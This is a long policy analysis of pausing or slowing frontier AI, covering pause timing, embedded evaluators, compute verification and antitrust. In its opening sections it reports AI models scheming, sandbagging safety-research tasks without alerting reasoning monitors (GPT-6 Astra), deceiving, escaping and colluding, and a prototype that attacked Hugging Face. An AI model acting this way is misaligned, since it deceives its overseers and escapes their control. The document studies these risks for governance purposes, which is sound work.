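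The automated researcher might also be misaligned itself. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that automated researchers could greatly improve methods for checking AI's work, but that the possibility of scheming, in which a model hides its aims while appearing cooperative, changes the analysis. OpenAI has seen a warning sign of this. GPT-6 Astra reportedly completed fewer tasks when they were framed as safety research, without alerting the monitors that read its reasoning (SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026)).

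### Would more time help?

In 2023 Amodei dismissed the idea of a pause because he saw no good use for the time, but he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. The automated research supports his view, since in 2023 its methods would have had little to study and no agents capable of doing the work. He is arguing for a slower pace rather than a full stop, but the same facts can support either.

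The older argument against stopping is that safety researchers need the most capable models. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* in 2024 that the company's safety work depended largely on access to frontier technology, and that staying close to the frontier was perhaps its top priority at that stage, subject to strict safety constraints. That argument is weaker now because developers already have models that deceive, escape and cooperate with each other, and have not learned to prevent any of this reliably. They could spend many months on these problems before running out of things to study. Eventually they would need a stronger model to test whether their solutions still worked, which is a reason to resume in small steps.

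The necessary length of a pause is disputed. One reply to *The Checklist* recommended planning for a delay of perhaps five years before anyone built wildly superhuman AI. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research in which each step depends on the last, so adding researchers, human or artificial, would not help much. If so, a pause of a year or two would end before the exit conditions were met.

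Another objection is that hardware and algorithms would continue to improve during a pause. Suppose that each year the computing power available for training quadruples and algorithms become three times as efficient. After a two-year pause, developers could train a model with 144 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as before. They could have trained that model by then without a pause, but the pause would have made them skip the models in between and lose the chance to learn from milder failures.

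Developers could avoid most of the jump by resuming in stages. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI tested models after every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. If developers had to make a new safety case at each of those intervals, a 144-fold increase would take eight, four or three steps respectively. This works only if every developer follows the steps, and after two years of waiting they would all be tempted to skip some. A limit on new data centers would also shrink the jump, but companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to building them.

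### The cost in lives

The strongest moral objection to delay is that people would die whom AI could have saved. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, quantifies this concern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

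Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by keeping their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it extended the 40 years to only 60, the limit would be about 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the danger over time, waiting another year makes sense as long as the risk of catastrophe falls by more than people lose by dying before the launch. In symbols, the best moment to launch comes when

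annual fall in risk = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

where p is the remaining risk of catastrophe, m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate afterward. Bostrom's 40 years correspond to an m₀ of 2.5%. At a 20% risk, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is falling by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

That death rate is too high for short delays. With a constant rate of 2.5%, about 200 million people would die in the first year, over three times the actual number, because in reality most deaths come late in life. The choice matters a great deal when the risk starts at 20%:

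| How fast safety research reduces the risk | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Best delay at today's death rate (about 0.75%) |
|---|---|---|
| By 10% of its current level each year | 8 months | 11 years |
| By half each year | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| By 90% each year | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. But even this model, which gives great weight to the people who would die waiting, can justify delays of several years. Bostrom points out that effective anti-aging treatments would justify longer delays, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

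Bostrom also considers only the interests of people already alive. Human extinction would prevent future generations from existing, and anyone who counts them will accept much longer delays to reduce its risk. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this restricted view was correct or the one he would endorse overall. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The choice of whose lives to count has practical consequences if the risk is as high as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimates. According to Axios, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

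In a more realistic version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research moves fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can examine the real system. He often finds it best to hurry until then and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy requires developers to build the dangerous system first and keep it under control while they study it. OpenAI could not keep a much weaker prototype under control in July, so the security conditions would have to be in place before training began.

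Exit conditions also work better than a fixed date in Bostrom's model, because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing safety tests and wait if it keeps failing. He assumes crude tests, which a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass four times out of five. Better tests would make the wait shorter or the launch safer. But the American lead of about eight months would cover only the shortest delay in the table, so any longer pause would depend on rivals pausing too.

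## How could anyone check that rivals had really paused?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an AI developer has paused. ChatGPT worked normally throughout OpenAI's September halt, and the public learned of the halt five days late. A rival that was holding back in return would want better proof than an announcement. Inspectors can watch training runs and question staff at a company that cooperates, but a state that means to cheat will show them only its declared sites, so somebody also has to find the hidden ones.

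### Evaluators inside a company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model start too late, because a misaligned model could already have sabotaged its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which outsiders can't learn by testing the model alone.

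In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival trying to confirm a pause for itself would most want that compute and training information.

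OpenAI signed narrower agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. The main terms appear in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
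| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

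Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on its requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full text. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the pilot program breaks Altman's promise but is still welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes it as much more restrictive than promised.

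None of the four assignments is to confirm that training has stopped. METR will study one run, so it cannot tell whether another has started in a different building. To certify a pause, an evaluator would need a list of all the company's computers, records of what each one did, and power readings to compare with the records.

The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks about having employees watch the evaluators work and banning evaluators from working inside two developers at once. That ban would make a joint pause harder to check, because the simplest way to hold two rivals to one standard is to send the same people to both.

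### What access achieved at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed is the best test so far of what deep access can achieve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR learned when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place models that were never released on the same timeline as the public ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected.

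The public saw much less and had to take much of the assessment on trust. But METR had the right to disclose where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

Redactions would do less damage to a report on a pause than to one on the speed of research. Readers need the data to judge an estimate of speed, but whether a training run has stopped is closer to a yes-or-no question, and an evaluator can answer it without revealing how the company trains its models. The rival would still have to believe that the evaluator had seen every relevant computer and would report any run that had not stopped.

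Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR also discloses that some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees.

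Gyges's objection about authority still applies to the terms Anthropic published a month later. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings or leave. METR's freedom to publish is an advantage, since bank regulators keep most examination findings confidential. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Evaluators would be much more like bank examiners if a law guaranteed them access and let a regulator act on their findings.

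### Counting a country's chips

If a state may cheat, inspectors cannot assume that they have seen every computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. It reviews eight proposals, including ones from RAND, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development. The proposals focus most on known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it gets harder as building a dangerous model takes less computing power.

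New chips would be the easiest to track, since very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those plants could register each chip and follow it to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because governments could halt production at any plant that refused. But they consider only technical feasibility, and China would have to admit inspectors to its own chip plants.

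Companies have already sold millions of chips without any such register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of all these chips. A count that was 1% short would miss about 200,000 chips.

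Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would start with the chips instead of searching for secret data centers. States would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that none were removed. This needs no new technology and could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

### Finding a data center by its power

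A large data center is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. A smaller data center may look like any other industrial building.

A cheater could split one large cluster among hundreds of small sites. In ordinary pretraining, all the chips update a single copy of the model after every batch of data, so they need very fast connections. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy and only occasionally exchanges changes with the others. Each site needs enough memory for a whole copy, but may need only an ordinary commercial internet connection.

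*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how an electricity grid could reveal hidden computing sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100 chips and draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. It runs day and night, while most businesses close. Of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load. Utilities can also compare the power entering a line with the total at the meters along it, and a gap points to a hidden user. A utility in British Columbia used this kind of comparison to find cannabis growers stealing power at sites about as large as those in Parshall's study, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

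A careful cheater would power the chips through a large factory's electricity meter. Inspectors would then have to visit factories, but finding one site would be enough to expose the whole network. If a cheater has hidden chips in 100 buildings, visiting a random 3% of candidate buildings gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the chips are in ten buildings, inspectors must visit 26% for the same chance. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency already carries out.

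The method suits a government policing its own companies. A cheating government would control the utility, and it could falsify the readings or build a private power plant, which Parshall's analysis leaves out. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters on the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines another way a state could cheat, by hiding 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It finds this feasible but very demanding, and recommends watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

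### How long would a hidden cluster need?

Suppose a state wants to train a model with 10^27 operations in secret. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100 chips could do it in two years. They would draw 32 megawatts and fill at least 5,000 square meters, including the cooling. To disguise that power use, the state would need to place them at an industrial site that used about five times as much. Only around 50 industrial sites in the United States use that much power, mostly facilities such as refineries, steel mills and chemical plants, so inspectors could visit them all.

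Two years is optimistic for the cheater, because the chips would have to run nonstop at about 80% of their top speed. At a more typical 40%, the run would take four years, and finishing in two would take 40,000 chips and 64 megawatts. But a cheater who waits for better algorithms needs less of everything. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the same model gets easier to hide very quickly:

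| Years of progress before the run starts | Operations needed | Time on 20,000 H100s | Power needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 4 years | 64 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 16 months | 21 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 5 months | 7 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 8 weeks | 2.4 MW |

After two years of such progress, the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Waiting also lets the cheater finish sooner. A run that started 16 months late would take 11 months and finish 21 months before one that started immediately.

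A pause that also restricted research would slow this down. Parshall gets a two-year window for finding the cluster by assuming that algorithms improve by only 50% a year under a treaty. At that rate, a run on 20,000 chips would still take 21 months after two years of progress. But 10^27 operations may be more than a cheater needs, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26. The hidden cluster could do 10^26 operations in about five months today, although the cheater would also need algorithms and data as good as Anthropic's.

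### What are the declared chips doing?

Even if inspectors found every data center, operators could still break the rules at declared sites. Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that forbidden computing leaves no physical traces in a data center. Data center inspectors would therefore need records and a way to check them.

One method is compute accounting. The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces of the logged work to see whether they get the same results. They then add up the chip-hours and check that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The records must be nearly complete, because at a site with 100,000 H100s, leaving 5% of chip time unexplained is equivalent to having 5,000 unsupervised chips, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 19 months.

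Neither side wants to show its code to the other, so the reruns would have to happen in a small data center that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, adds that researchers still need tests for code and data written to fool the rerun.

A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between them. The groups could answer users' questions but could not exchange the large updates that training requires. This would work less well against distributed training, in which sites exchange updates less often. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives a limit of 25 gigabits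 per second. Parshall finds that this would hardly hinder a cheater except at the smallest sites, so a useful limit would have to be much lower. If inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off.

### Devices on chips, and people who talk

Hardware could do some of the checking without a permanent team of inspectors. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations, because a reply cannot travel faster than light and its delay therefore limits how far away the chip can be. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake its location. More ambitiously, a device could sit beside the chip in a sealed case, take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and destroy the chip if somebody opened the case.

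In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of such a device in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. Hastings-Woodhouse, drawing on an earlier report, expects such mechanisms to take several years to develop and deploy. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still considered it an open question whether add-on devices could cover every chip that lacks built-in security. Baker and colleagues warn that states will probably be able to get around both built-in and add-on devices until researchers make substantial progress.

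Human sources are available sooner. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence as three layers of verification, and consider whistleblower programs ready to use. How well human sources work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people work on a hidden project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. It is also 18% with 200 people if fear reduces each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%. Whistleblower protection therefore has to include a safe way to reach foreign inspectors and, for some people, a way to leave the country with their families. If AI agents took over research, fewer people would know enough to report it.

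| Method | Readiness | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Usable now | None, if states grant access |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible now | None, if the few suppliers cooperate |
| Satellite surveillance | Reliable above about 10 MW | None |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Usable now, effect uncertain | None |
| Monitoring the grid for small sites | Tested on real power recordings | No estimate |
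| Rerunning declared work | Needs shared, trusted data centers | Years |
| Devices attached to existing chips | Needs development | Under two years for one version, by a 2024 estimate |
| Secure mechanisms built into chips | Needs new chips | Several years |

Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, by using physical access in place of missing technology. States would need much more intrusive inspections at first, but could relax them as the technology improved.

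### Work that looks innocent

Large pretraining runs are the easiest kind of AI development to check, because they keep thousands of chips busy for months. Parshall confirms an earlier finding that the rhythm of power use distinguishes training from ordinary use of a model.

Reinforcement learning blurs that distinction because generating the model's attempts at a task is the same kind of calculation as answering customers, and a developer can spread it over many sites with modest connections. Slowing a data center's links while still letting it serve customers would therefore not stop it from generating attempts. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer of 2026 was reinforcement learning, so an outsider could not have confirmed those pauses from satellite images and power readings.

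Ordinary use is even harder to police if the agreement forbids AI agents from improving AI. An agent that writes a bank's software and one that rewrites a training program may run on the same model and chips. Someone would have to examine the work itself to tell them apart, which would expose customers' data and the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights inside a few secure data centers and monitoring everything the model does there. That could work for a developer's closed models, but not for models whose weights anyone can download.

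Algorithmic research may leave almost nothing to inspect. A researcher can test an idea on a few chips or work it out on paper, and remember the result. Baker and colleagues deliberately cover only the use of thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's proposals would also monitor where AI researchers work, but this would be intrusive and easy to evade in a country that wanted to cheat. Yet this research shrinks the hidden cluster from 64 megawatts to 7. If inspectors could not verify a halt to research, the agreement would have to lower its compute limits every year, and they would have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

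### How much detection is enough?

Inspectors do not need to catch every cheater. Suppose a state gains G if its secret project succeeds and loses P if others find it in time, and let d be the chance that they do. Cheating has a negative expected value once dP is greater than (1 − d)G, which means that

d > G / (G + P)

If the penalty equals the gain, a detection rate above 50% is enough to deter cheating. If the penalty is four times the gain, a rate above 20% is enough, but if it is only a quarter of the gain, inspectors need more than 80%. A state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would value the gain so highly that no realistic penalty could deter it. Inspectors would then have to find the project almost every time, and early enough to stop it.

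Several imperfect methods can together detect most hidden projects. Three independent methods that each find 40% of hidden projects will together find 78%. They will find fewer if one trick defeats all of them, for example when a government controls both the electricity meters and the people who might talk.

Shorter projects are also harder to catch. To have an even chance of catching a two-year project before it finishes, inspectors need to find about 29% of such projects a year. For a five-month project, the figure is about 80%. By the earlier arithmetic, two years of rapid algorithmic progress would shorten the 20,000-chip run to about five months.

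China would also need to detect cheating faster than the United States would. If the United States is eight months ahead when both countries stop, a secret Chinese project working at its usual pace would need about eight months to catch up. If American inspectors found it within six months, the United States could resume development with a small lead. China would have no such margin, because an American developer that cheated would be extending its lead from the first day.

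## Can companies in one country agree to slow down together?

An American developer's closest rivals are other American developers, and one government can inspect them all, so a slowdown among them would avoid most of the problems of checking on China. In September 2026 the heads of the four leading American developers said they wanted to slow down. By early December Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed some of their work, but no two companies had agreed on a limit. Each still fears that a rival will keep going, and American law may forbid competitors from making such an agreement.

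### From the July statement to the White House

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July came from companies that compete directly. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the US government for tools to slow automated AI research, but John Schulman of Thinking Machines commented that he would also like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

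Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday, September 12. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

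Any of the companies could have slowed down at any time. But Martin thinks they see their position as a prisoner's dilemma, and endorsing an essay does not assure rivals that a company will actually slow down.

On September 29, Trump gathered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", which means a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According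 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident forced the delay and that Anthropic is using the time to protect the models' weights better and improve their alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the company's most senior capabilities leads, are moving to safety and security work.

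Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. This sacrifice was stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than anything it signed in September, but Anthropic made it alone. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

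### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out three steps in September, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each company lets embedded evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and asked governments to require it of other companies. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

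Only the second step would slow the American race directly. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. By November he had moved from asking companies to coordinate to asking Congress to bind them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally.
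2. Government agencies or third parties would test and audit the companies' work.
3. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would pace the frontier more generally.

The first element covers internal use, so it would have applied to the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. For the fourth, which is the most original, Amodei suggests making the waiting period described earlier a legal requirement. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 and may lengthen the wait.

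During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays the next generation by w × (1 − 1/g) days:

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
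| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows research only slightly while each new model is a modest help, and slows it more as models take over the work. If every model had to build its own successor, and could do it almost instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, compared with six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait. Fourteen days is too short to stop an intelligence explosion, but it gives evaluators a first look at each model.

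The table also suggests why Anthropic did not adopt the longer wait alone. If each new model doubled the speed of research, then over four generations a company with a 60-day wait would fall 120 days behind a rival with no wait. That is more than the usual gap between American companies. With a 14-day wait, it would fall 28 days behind. A legal requirement to wait would remove this disadvantage, at least among American companies.

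Amodei still rejects a full stop. He writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Why an agreement might break the law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing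 products.

Companies could argue that an AI pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and defended the ban by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so an industry could not exempt itself by claiming that competition was unsafe.

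Frontier AI may be different because the harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the developer, whereas the engineers' ban affected what clients paid. Felstead therefore thinks a court might view a monitored pause more favorably if a dangerous test result had triggered it. But if the companies lost in court, they could owe private plaintiffs treble damages, so a pause that cost customers $2 billion could cost the companies $6 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials have decided not to.

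The legal risk depends heavily on how companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the main options in *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper. In their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The companies investigate and reduce the danger, and resume once they meet defined safety thresholds. Unlike the open letter of the same year, the scheme has a trigger and an exit condition. Felstead assesses three versions of it and adds the option of a law:

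| Design | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The companies, by a promise to each other | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor, under a separate contract with each company | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
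| Legal requirement | Congress | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would help make a pause work, but they would also help antitrust prosecutors show that an agreement exists and what it says. Voluntary pauses avoid this problem but give rivals no commitment to rely on.

The mutual auditor is the most interesting option because part of it already exists. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI under separate arrangements, though neither company has given it the power to trigger a pause. The main legal weakness is the cross-commitment, under which one company's failed test makes another company stop. Each company could instead stop only when its own model fails. If all of them used the same test and threshold, they would still stop at roughly the same level of capability, and the leader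 would lose only its lead of a few months. A court could treat the shared threshold as an agreement, but the companies would have a better defense than if they had promised each other to stop.

### What could make it lawful?

Some forms of cooperation are legally safer than a joint pause. Felstead (2025), in the longer paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, none of which requires a company to sell less. Altman was therefore right that companies could do a lot without an exemption. A company can also choose independently to copy another's policy, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, because that involves no agreement. But companies would need more legal protection to agree to the limits on the rate of progress in Amodei's second step.

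The antitrust authorities could partly clarify whether companies may agree to a pause. On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance on collaborations among competitors, having withdrawn their old guidelines in December 2024. In several submissions, respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead would like the agencies to explain in new guidelines when courts should weigh the merits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. As of June, the agencies had not issued any. Even with new guidance, a state or a customer could still sue.

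A pause is hard to defend even to people who favor collaboration in AI. A comment from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, praises such collaboration and argues that regulators should not object just because competitors coordinate. But it says regulators should ask whether a collaboration reduces consumer welfare by restricting output or suppressing innovation, and a pause deliberately delays both new products and new ideas.

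The Defense Production Act might also let companies agree to slow down, because it gives them a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But Congress wrote it mainly to get more goods produced, so a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to develop AI more slowly. Using the act this way would also require a president who wanted the companies to slow down.

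*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that slowed down together could sell their current models for longer and spend less on the next ones, which a cartel might want even if AI posed no danger. Felstead, who takes the danger seriously, also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it to collude. One sensible condition would be that companies use the computing power they save for safety research and let outsiders verify this.

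A law requiring every developer to stop at a stated capability threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Rules for companies that will not join

A single competitor that refuses to slow down can undermine a voluntary agreement. Suppose five companies slow to half speed while a sixth, three months behind, continues at full speed. The sixth would catch up in six months, by the formula used earlier for national leads. The five would have to trust it, slow down only briefly, or persuade the government to make it slow down too.

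The standards body that Hassabis has proposed could write the common tests that Amodei wants, probably faster than Congress could. But if membership is voluntary, a company that dislikes the standards can leave. A government could fix that by requiring membership or by making the body's approval a condition for selling a model. If the standards limited how fast members could develop AI, the body might also need a legal mandate to protect it from antitrust claims.

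The White House has moved toward vetting models before release, but has not settled on a system. In May it was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before deployment, according to press reports described by Hardin (2026) in *White House working group on AI*. On June 1 it issued an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security. Later that month the administration halted the deployment of Anthropic's Fable, which showed that it could stop a company without the company's agreement. In September it chose a voluntary accord. A company could reasonably conclude that it can't predict whether the government would block a given model.

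Amodei wanted something more predictable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he argued the government should have the power to block dangerous models. This would bind every American company equally, but a check before release would still miss internal models. A post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, includes the view that the government could already require companies to pace themselves, and that this would take little time to set up. Whether existing law gives officials the authority to do so is a separate question.

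Congress has several outlines to choose from. On June 2 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, proposing a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026). That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft of a Great American AI Act. Amodei's principles followed in November. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, and that may improve the chances of a law. But Trump could veto it, and he could argue that the accord he obtained in September makes a law unnecessary.

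One dispute is over preemption, where a federal law stops states from making their own rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz agrees that states must stay free to go further on frontier AI, though he would accept preemption on more ordinary matters such as labeling AI content. Preemption matters for a slowdown because states have so far been more willing to regulate than the federal government. California's SB 53 already applies to frontier developers whether or not they consent, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 1, 2027. A weak federal law that overrode them could leave less regulation than there is now.

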